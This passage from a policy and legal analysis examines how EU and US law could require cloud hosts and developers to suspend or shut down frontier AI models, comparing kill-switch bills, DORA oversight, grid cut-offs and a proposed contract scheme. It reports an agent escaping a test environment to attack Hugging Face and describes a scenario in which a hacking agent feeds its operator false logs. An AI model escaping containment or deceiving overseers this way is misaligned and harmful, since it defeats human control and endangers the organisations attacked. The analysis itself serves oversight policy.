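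The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 by early December. In November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, up to removal from the market, which suggests the Commission had not yet gone that far.

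Part of the hesitation may be legal. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and it largely exempts research and testing before then. A recall is also the wrong remedy for a model that runs only on machines its developer rents. Someone would have to stop the machines, and the Act gives the Commission no power to order their owner to do so.

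### Does the host have any duty?

A host that runs Fable under Anthropic's name has no duties under the AI Act's rules for models. It is not the provider, because it did not develop the model, and it is not a deployer, because it does not use the model for its own work. It is not a distributor either, because Fable is a model and Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI system available. In a similar case in the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to an online repository hosted by another company remains the provider.

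The AI Act leaves a gap for cloud hosts of models. Its definition of "making available on the market" covers supplying a model for use in the EU, which describes a cloud catalogue quite well, but the Act attaches no duty to making a model available. By contrast, a distributor that believes a high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that the provider or another responsible company does. Extending this rule to models would require hosts to act on what they know, though not before December 2027 on the current timetable.

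Under Article 25(1), a company that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk AI system also becomes its provider, and the original provider must cooperate with it. There is no matching rule for models. If a host sold Fable under its own brand, whether it became the model's provider would depend on whether it had "had the model developed", and buying a licence to a finished model fits that phrase poorly. The guidelines do treat a company as the model's provider in one related case, where it builds a model into a product for the EU market even though the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the licence.

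Hosts acquire duties under the Act when they build their own products. When Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its Bing chatbot, it became the provider of that system, and once the transparency rules took effect, it had to tell users that they were talking to a machine. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also providers of the models they train. A host can therefore have a provider's duties for some models in its cloud catalogue and no duties under the Act for others.

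The omnibus may have given the AI Office limited power over hosts. It put the office in charge of systems that come from the same company as the model behind them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and gave it the powers of product safety authorities. As a last resort against a serious risk, the office can require an online service provider to restrict access to a website or app through which a company offers its product. It could perhaps use this power to have a provider other than OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Europe. It can also fine companies that disobey its decisions on systems up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. Neither power covers models that customers reach through a cloud platform, which is how most businesses use Fable.

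### DORA: what a bank's contract must say

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 to about 20 kinds of financial company, including banks and most insurers. It treats cloud services as information and communication technology (ICT) services, and paid access to a model almost certainly counts as one too. As under the GDPR, the financial company remains fully responsible for what it hands to a supplier. It must also keep a register of all its ICT contracts, which its supervisor can inspect.

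Every contract must describe the service, specify where the supplier provides it and stores the data, set conditions for subcontracting, and give the customer termination rights and minimum notice periods. The supplier must help when an incident occurs, free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand, and must cooperate with the customer's supervisors. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit, and a duty on the supplier to report developments that might materially affect the service.

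For critical functions, the customer must also have an exit plan and test it. An insurer that depends on Fable to approve payments must know how it would carry on if the service failed or the contract ended, and the contract must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period. Exit plans commonly assume that if one supplier fails, another can take over. That assumption would have failed on 12 June, when Fable disappeared from every cloud at once. An insurer that had planned to move from Bedrock to Vertex AI would have found Fable unavailable there too, but a tested fallback to another developer's model would have worked.

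DORA mainly protects continuity of service, which conflicts somewhat with a power to suspend. If a host stops a model at once to prevent harm to outsiders, it causes the kind of sudden interruption that the transition period is meant to prevent. DORA has no rule for reconciling the two, so a law on suspension would need to state that an emergency stop does not breach the customer's contract, and perhaps require customers to prepare for one.

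These terms also help offset customers' weak bargaining power. DORA makes banks responsible for obtaining them, but every bank in the EU has to ask for the same terms, and large cloud providers now offer standard clauses for this purpose.

### How far the supervisors can go

Supervisors who examined banks one by one would not see what happens if a cloud used by hundreds of them failed. DORA therefore lets the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate suppliers as critical based on how many financial companies rely on them and how hard they would be to replace. The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. It includes the European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

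One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. It can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and require reports on what the supplier has done. If a supplier does not cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual sales of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million in total.

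The overseer can also recommend changes, for instance to security or subcontracting, but these penalties do not apply to a supplier that ignores a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow a recommendation or explain why it will not, and the overseer can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks and insurers to partly or completely suspend their use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk, or to end their contracts.

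Under DORA, the authorities can question the host and then order its customers to leave. Unlike Article 28 of the GDPR, DORA provides for an authority that examines the host continuously and does not have to wait for a breach. DORA is weaker in one respect, because a data protection regulator can ban a processor's processing outright.

| | GDPR | AI Act, rules for models | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
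| Who has the main duty | Controller | Provider (the developer) | Bank or insurer |
| What the required contract covers | Instructions, security, sub-processors, deletion, audits | Information and technical access, only for high-risk systems | Performance, locations, audits, notice, exit |
| Whom the authorities can question | Controller and processor | Provider | Bank or insurer, and critical suppliers |
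| Whom they can order to stop | Controller or processor | Provider | Bank or insurer |

DORA has one useful rule for suppliers based abroad. Financial companies may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. Berlin's data protection commissioner had no comparable power over DeepSeek.

The supervisors could ask AWS today how fast it can switch off a model for its financial customers and whether it has ever tried. They could not order it to switch one off within hours, and their procedure begins with a 60-day reply period, which is too slow for an emergency. Their mandate is also limited to the stability of the financial system. If Fable began helping people to make weapons but still sorted insurance claims reliably, DORA would give them little reason to intervene.

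## American shutdown bills, 2024 to 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that only hosts a model has no duty to shut it down. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have given hosts that duty, but the governor vetoed it. The states that legislated afterwards required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In July 2026 members of Congress revived the idea of compulsory shutdown in two bills that treat hosts quite differently.

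### California's clause for computing clusters

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut down the training run, the finished model and any modified versions. This requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, since nobody can recall a file that is already public. Because of that limit, a developer could also argue that a copy on somebody else's cloud was outside its control.

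The bill addressed that gap by giving separate duties to operators of large computing clusters. A cluster counted if its linked machines could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 50,000 to 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips common at the time. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and its purpose in using the machines. The operator also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of whatever the customer was using to train or run models.

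Banks have similar duties to identify their customers. The operator did not have to judge whether a model was dangerous, which a company renting out machines would have struggled to do. But the bill created no quick way to tell the operator when to act. California's attorney general could ask a court for an order, and no agency could issue one itself.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was doing risky work. In his veto message, he mentioned the companies that supply computing power but did not separately object to their duties, so the veto is little evidence of whether the cluster clause would have worked.

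### What the states require instead

Newsom signed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, a year later. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the earlier bill's clause on computing clusters and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

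New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 shares California's definition of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Trahan's office wrote for one of the federal bills describes the California, New York and Illinois measures as closely related laws on frontier safety, in a field made up of public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

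These laws could help an insurer in Chicago learn how Anthropic assesses the dangers of Fable, but they would not ensure that AWS could stop the copy on Bedrock. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have imposed a shutdown duty on hosts.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken out of an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's printed copy is dated 13 July, so the text predates the disclosure.

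The bill covers AI systems whose development needed more than $100 million of computing power at current American cloud prices, so the threshold in operations changes with those prices. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half the threshold in SB 1047. If the rent halved, the threshold would double, and the bill would no longer cover some older models, although they would be no safer than before.

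Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring companies to maintain four technical abilities:

- They must be able to stop inference.
- They must be able to end users' access.
- They must be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service.
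- They must be able to shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used for their 2023 list. The bill includes no power to stop a training run.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include a model's interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from monitoring, and a loss of control. Companies would have 15 days to report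 an incident, so officials who depended on that report might not learn for two weeks that they had the power to act.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the weights and the system's records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. These requirements would improve on the situation in June 2026, when no rule required anyone to warn customers or verify that Fable had stopped.

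The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The company could face penalties, after a hearing, of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the four abilities and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill sets no end date for an order and no procedure for lifting one.

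### Would the bill cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes a duty on developers, but the bill's text is broader. It defines a "covered entity" as a company that operates a covered system, or a product that incorporates one, and makes it available to others through an interface or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year. The definition does not mention training. The only exemption is for companies that operate or offer the technology purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so no commercial cloud service could claim it.

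The table applies the first two conditions to the routes through which customers reach models.

| Route | Who operates the model | Who offers it | Is the host covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, with Anthropic as seller | Yes, if its revenue is high enough |
| Fable on Google Vertex AI | Google | Google, with Anthropic as seller | Yes, if its revenue is high enough |
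| Fable in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft, through its catalogue | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Yes, if its revenue is high enough |
| Machines rented to a developer | Developer | Developer | No |

Microsoft's position on Fable is doubtful because someone could describe Foundry as a product that incorporates the model, even though Anthropic runs the model. The description fits GitHub Copilot better, since that is a finished product with the model inside.

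The revenue condition is harder to apply. When an insurer buys Fable on Bedrock, it contracts with Anthropic but AWS invoices it, and the legislation does not specify which company's revenue that is. It is also unclear whether a company counts revenue from all its covered models together or from each one separately. If each model counts separately, a new one has no revenue from the previous year, so an order in June 2026 could not have reached even Anthropic for Fable 5, which was three days old. Adding up all the models avoids that result, and Congress is very unlikely to have meant to exempt every model in its first year.

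Even if AWS is a covered entity, it might not have to be able to stop Fable. The duty applies to a covered technology "of such covered entity". That could mean only a model the company owns, but it more naturally includes models a host runs for others, because the definition connects a company to a technology through operating and offering it. Amazon and Google would then have to be able to stop Claude on their own platforms, and Microsoft would have to be able to stop OpenAI's models on Azure.

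The department could settle whether hosts are covered without a court ruling, because the bill requires it to revise both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. Officials could name hosts expressly or leave them out. They would also need to clarify what an order to the developer means for its hosts. Anthropic would have to notify AWS, as an operator of Fable, but the notice would not oblige AWS to act. To be sure of stopping every copy, the Secretary would have to order each host as well.

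### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House the same day, with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the bill covers safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would let the government stop training and act before an incident occurs.

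The risk must be that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that provides help with a weapon that goes beyond what is publicly available, carries out attacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The Secretary could begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order lasting 90 days, which could be renewed only with a new finding.

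The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. If a developer requested a hearing the day after receiving an order, it might wait until day 31 for a decision, and the order would lapse a week later unless the Secretary had made it final. Fable was back on Anthropic's own services after 18 days, so a suspension of that length could end before the hearing led to a decision.

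### How a developer's order reaches its hosts

Section 8 also binds anyone who, "with actual notice of the order", acts "in concert or participation with" the developer in the activity that the order suspends. American courts use similar wording in injunctions to stop defendants from evading them with someone else's help. Violating the order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to 10 years in prison.

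If Anthropic defied an order and AWS kept running Fable for Anthropic, the order would bind AWS as soon as AWS knew of it. That would have closed one gap in the June order.

The harder case is a host that resists while the developer complies. Suppose Anthropic asks AWS to withdraw Fable, and AWS refuses because its customers depend on Fable. Because AWS is then opposing the developer, its lawyers could argue that it is no longer acting in concert with anyone. The government could answer that AWS is still taking part in a deployment that Anthropic began. Naming hosts in the text would remove the argument.

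An order also binds a host only if the host knows about it. The bill requires that orders be served on the developer and that final orders be published, but it does not require provisional orders to be published or the developer to tell its hosts. A provisional order could therefore run for 45 days without binding a host that nobody had informed. The AI Kill Switch Act handles this better because it requires notice to operators.

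The order extends to modified versions of the model. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would cover an insurer's fine-tuned copy on Bedrock, which the original developer cannot reach, and a new model that another company trained largely on the suspended model's answers. But the order does not bind everyone who runs a covered model. A host that downloads public weights and has no dealings with the developer is probably not acting "in concert" with the developer.

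Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act combines these features in the same way:

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Developer, with separate duties for cluster operators | Company that runs and sells the model | Developer |
| Hosts | Must identify large customers and be able to cut them off | Covered if they run and sell the model and earn enough from it | Bound after notice if they take part in the suspended activity |
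| Ability to stop required in advance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can order a stop | A court | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| When | On a lawsuit | After an incident | When catastrophe is imminent |
| Time limit | Set by the court | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |

### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

Hosts already face one federal rule about who uses their machines, though for another purpose. American rules prevented Chinese developers from importing advanced Nvidia chips, but the developers had been renting them in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

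To know whether it needs a licence, a host has to know who its large customers are and how much computing power they use. The first half of SB 1047's cluster clause requires nearly the same thing, so the licensing rule weakens the argument that identifying customers is too much to ask of a cloud company. The rule has no equivalent to the clause's second half, which requires a host to be able to stop a model within hours. It can deny a host chips or make it turn a customer away, but it would not apply to an American customer running a dangerous model.

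### Where the bills stand

The AI Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, and they will hold the majority in the new Congress, so he would be well placed to reintroduce it.

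The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is under revision because of its effect on the states. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on developers. In a summary published on 19 November, Trahan described a version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text accompanying the summary. Lieu also says he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from going further.

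The original clause would have left states more room than this dispute suggests. Its three subjects do not include a duty to be able to shut down a model, and the clause preserves state rules for companies that only deploy models. California could therefore have revived the cluster clause from SB 1047 even under the July text.

Senators have been drafting their own bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

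### Who decides, and on what grounds?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act conflict on who would use it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to that section. If Congress passed both texts unchanged, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order on the ground that it was not issued under Section 8. A cross-reference between the two bills would resolve the conflict.

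The objection about grounds is stronger against the AI Kill Switch Act. Its definition of a loss of control includes a model altering "operational rules" without authorisation, and sets no minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that changed a setting its operator had told it to leave alone might qualify. The Secretary would still have to choose a proportionate response, which might be closing one account, but could consider a full shutdown over a small fault.

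The same definition excludes incidents in red-teaming or "other structured testing." Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. It is uncertain whether the bill would cover the attack. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model attacking another company has left that environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing." Companies should not have to argue about this during an attack.

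The FRONTIER Act requires a much graver danger, but officials would have to predict it. Amazon's discovery about Fable shows how contested such a prediction can be. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same work, which would have given it a good case at a hearing because the bill excludes publicly available help.

A government could also misuse either power against a developer it disliked. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would choose the officer who hears the developer's objections, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. By then, customers might have moved to a competitor. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court sooner, but would allow an order to continue indefinitely.

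Supporters can reply that in June officials stopped Anthropic's models without any of the safeguards in the FRONTIER Act. The Act would require the Secretary to give reasons, state the conditions for lifting an order and send Congress a copy within three days. It would also forbid a second provisional order on the same facts. Lieu defends his own bill by arguing that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

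That reply is persuasive about process, but less so about protection against another letter like June's. The FRONTIER Act excludes other powers only where the government acts substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could say it was acting to keep a model from foreign military users, the reason it gave Anthropic.

### Cutting the power

If a developer and its host would not or could not stop a model, officials might try to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. If companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might also not know where the model was running, and backup power could keep a data centre going, as it did in two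 recent events when data centres lost their connection to the grid.

Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses and put cutting grid power last because it is the most costly and least precise. The first five are monitoring, disconnecting the model or revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, and forcing network companies to disconnect the data centre. The developer or cloud provider would handle the early steps, and the data centre's operator would shut down the site. However, a developer cannot shut down copies running on machines it does not control, and an operator may be unwilling to act or impossible to reach.

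They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to stop it. This is fair to the FRONTIER Act, which does not require developers or hosts to prepare, but less fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires the technical ability to stop a system to be in place in advance, and inspections after an order. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. If cutting the electricity is an unreliable last resort, there is a stronger case for making the earlier steps work.

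One scenario from Colgan and colleagues is harder for the supporters to answer. In it, a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model's weights, trains the model further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends its own operator false logs. The developer has no control over this copy.

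The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not bind anyone who could stop the agent. The company that runs the agent is unlikely to earn $500 million from it, the developer does not operate that copy, and the data centre only rents out space. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order to the developer would extend to the modified model. The order would bind the company if taking part under a licence counts as acting in concert, but it is much less certain to bind the data centre, which has no contract with the developer.

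SB 1047 would not have filled the gap either, because its clause on clusters applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a model takes far less. Colgan and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a model could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those where it could have been trained.

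## A controller and processor scheme for suspension, tested

In many of the cases so far, the company that received an order could not carry it out without another company's help. The table shows who received the order, who could act, who knew of the problem and how long it took. The times are measured between different events, so they show where delays arose but cannot be used to rank the regulators.

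| Case | Who received the order | Who could act | Who knew the details | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook fan page | The academy | Facebook; the academy could only close its page | Facebook | Ten years and three weeks from the order to the last judgment |
| Microsoft 365 | European Commission | Microsoft | Microsoft | 16 months from the order to the end of the case |
| Danish Chromebooks | Helsingør, then 53 municipalities | Google | Google | 23 months from the first ban to Google's promise |
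| Advanced | Nobody | Advanced | Advanced | More than a year between having a second login check and the attack |
| Capita | Nobody | Capita | Capita | 58 hours from the alert to isolating the computer |
| Deezer's data at Mobius | Mobius, by contract | Mobius | Some Mobius employees | 34 months from the end of the contract until the copy was gone |
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Ten days from the data leak to the order |
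| DeepSeek's app in Germany | Apple and Google, by a notice that did not bind them | DeepSeek, Apple and Google | DeepSeek | No removal apparent after 17 months |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS and Google for the copies they ran | Amazon, which told Anthropic and officials | Four hours and five minutes from the letter to AWS's notice |

OpenAI and Anthropic complied quickly because each could block users itself or require its cloud hosts to do so. The Commission and the Danish municipalities needed a supplier to change its service, which took more than a year. Capita had the alert, the means to act on it and an internal target for responding, but still responded slowly. The company that ran the machines usually knew most about the problem, but in the slowest cases the order went to someone else.

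### Contract terms for stopping a model

The scheme below applies the GDPR's controller and processor roles to suspension. It is original, made to test the comparison, and no legislature has adopted it.

A "model controller" is whoever decides whether to offer a model and on what terms. A "model processor" is whoever runs a copy on the model controller's instructions. For Fable on Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic would be the model controller and AWS the model processor. The roles would depend on the facts, a company could hold both, and a regulator could give orders to either. Article 28(1) of the GDPR lets a controller use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. Similarly, a developer could place its model only with a host that had shown it could stop the model.

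The contract between them would contain seven terms:

1. Instructions. The host suspends the model, or part of its use, on the developer's documented instruction. Only people named in an annex may give one, and the host verifies it through a second channel.
2. Time limit. The host closes an account within one hour of the instruction and stops the whole model, in every region, within four.
3. Confirmation. The host reports when it answered the last request, which copies it has stopped and which it could not stop.
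4. Sub-hosts. The host places copies with another company only with the developer's written authorisation and on the same terms. It is liable to the developer for that company's failures.
5. Drills and audits. Twice a year, on a date the developer chooses, the host suspends a test deployment and hands over the timings. The developer and the regulator may inspect the records.
6. Warnings. The host tells the developer within 24 hours if it finds a serious weakness, serious misuse or a theft of weights. If it believes lives are at risk, it tells the regulator at the same time.
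7. Weights. When the contract ends, the host returns or deletes every copy, as the developer chooses, including backups and test copies, and certifies that it has done so. During a suspension it keeps the weights and records intact.

Most of these terms adapt the compulsory ones in Article 28(3). The time limits are new and follow the response times that the ICO used to judge Capita. Those times were for isolating a computer, and safely stopping a model that thousands of companies rely on may take longer. The drills would show whether four hours is realistic.

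A single time limit has to cover the whole chain, starting from the developer's first instruction. If a host, its sub-host and a reseller each had four hours from being notified, the last copy could stay in use for 12 hours.

The confirmation term addresses a gap in the June record. In its public notice, which IsDown copied in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS did not report when access ended.

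The warning term goes further than the GDPR by requiring the host to warn the regulator as well as the developer when lives are at risk. The deletion term needs care with customised models, because deleting everything when a developer and host end their contract would destroy the versions that customers have trained on their own data. The contract would have to give customers notice and time to move, except in an emergency.

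Large hosts normally write their own contracts, so a public authority would have to set the terms. The GDPR offers a model, since it lets the European Commission lay down standard clauses for processing contracts. The law would also have to treat a regulator's order as an instruction under the first term. Otherwise, hosts could have no instruction to follow if a developer refused to act.

### A developer renting bare computing power

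When a developer rents machines and runs the model on them itself, it is the model controller and has both the duty and the ability to stop the model. The scheme adds something only if the developer refuses, disappears or loses control of its own systems, in which case the host would have to step in.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged that closing a customer's account is highly feasible, because the host controls the hardware. They found that a host could not stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, though they thought this might change with some technical effort. A host ordered to stop one model might therefore have to shut down everything the developer ran on its machines, including its payroll and the systems its engineers needed to investigate the fault. Requiring developers to keep each frontier model in a separate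 account would let the host stop one model by closing its account, without shutting down the rest.

The GDPR test is unhelpful here because it normally treats a company that rents out storage as a processor, even if the company never opens a file. If the scheme copied that rule, the host would have to warn of misuse it cannot see. If the scheme instead covered only companies that run the model, a host that only rents out infrastructure would have no duty, even when it was the only party left that could act. A lighter duty suits the facts better, requiring the host to know which accounts hold frontier models and to be able to close them when ordered.

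### Weights the developer cannot reach

Bedrock fits the scheme well. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps each developer's models in a dedicated deployment account that the developer cannot enter. Anthropic would have the duty to instruct and AWS the duty to carry out the instruction, and both were able to do their part in June. The duty to warn would matter more now than in June, because AWS now shares no customer content with developers, so Anthropic might learn of an attack on Bedrock only if AWS told it.

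The scheme is much harder to apply when the customer is a military. In March 2026 the US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memorandum that the company might disable its model, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. A federal court ruled the designation unlawful in August. It was undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was on the department's systems, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that a safeguard gave them, and its usage rules were purely contractual. In April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had told a federal appeals court it had no kill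 switch.

Under the scheme, Anthropic would be the model controller and could instruct the department or its contractor to stop, and they would be technically able to comply. But the contract would give Anthropic the kind of power the department had feared, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the company that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Washington's position was inconsistent. In March one department treated a possible shutdown by Anthropic as a security threat, and in June another threatened the company with penalties unless it restricted two models at once.

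The GDPR test would probably make the department the controller, since it decides what the model is for. Anthropic had insisted on excluding only two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That allocation makes sense for decisions about use, but a customer may not know of a flaw that the developer has found elsewhere. The developer cannot quietly repair the flaw either, because a deployed Claude model is static and Anthropic has to replace it with a newly trained one. For military systems, a more workable scheme would give the developer a duty to warn and a named official inside the department the power to suspend.

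### A host selling under its own licence

Suppose a cloud company buys the right to run a model and sells it to customers on its own terms. OpenAI's models on Azure come close to this, because Microsoft both runs and offers them. The developer decided to license the model and the host decided to sell it, so both would be model controllers. Each could stop its own copies, but the developer could stop the host's only if the licence allowed it to recall the model.

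The GDPR test would probably make the two companies joint controllers. That is a plausible way to assign responsibility, but it gives neither company the power to command the other. The scheme would therefore need its own rule that either company could stop the copies on that cloud, but both would have to agree before restarting them. Hosts would probably pay less for a licence on those terms, because they could lose a product they had built a business on.

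The definition of a controller could also become too broad to be useful. Duhs (2026, *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?*) argues that courts and regulators increasingly find companies to be controllers. In an early example, *Google Spain* (2014), Google argued that its search engine had no knowledge of the personal data on the pages it listed. The Court of Justice still found Google to be a controller, because search engines played a decisive role in spreading the data. The ICO has likewise rejected the industry's argument that developers become processors once others deploy their models.

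Under the reasoning in *Google Spain*, any host with a catalogue might be a model controller for everything in it. AWS would then have the same role for Fable, which it sells on Anthropic's terms, as for a model it sells on its own terms. It would be unclear who was in charge of suspending Fable. The scheme should therefore define the controller by who sets the terms of sale, which is a narrower test than who helps a model reach the public.

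### Open weights on any server

A developer that publishes its weights can stop only its own service. The scheme would name it as model controller for the release, but it could not fulfil the duty to recall the other copies. *Fashion ID* points to a more sensible limit, under which the developer is responsible for its decision to publish and each company that runs a copy is responsible for that copy.

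An insurer that runs DeepSeek's R1 in a rented data centre in Frankfurt would be the model controller of its own copy, and could switch it off. If AWS offers R1 in its catalogue, AWS would be the model controller there. A host would therefore have a heavier duty for an open-weight model than for Fable, where it only follows Anthropic's instructions. This seems right, since no developer can withdraw an open-weight model on the host's behalf. But AWS keeps no prompts for abuse checks on four of OpenAI's open-weight models, so it would lack those records for models where its duty is heavier.

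The GDPR test can be applied to each known copy of a model, but it cannot be used to find the others. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, so a scheme that copied this exemption would leave out somebody running a dangerous model at home. A criminal who rented machines under a false name would formally be a model controller but would ignore the duties. Only the host's duty to close the account would then be useful, and only if somebody noticed what the account was doing.

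### Purposes and physical control

The same objection applies to all four arrangements. The GDPR assigns roles mainly by who decides the purpose of the processing, whereas stopping a model depends on who controls the machines. Mayer Brown (2020) noted that the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines classed the choice of hardware among the "non-essential means" that a processor may decide. That is reasonable for a payslip, which is equally sensitive on any server, but the hardware running a model determines who can switch it off.

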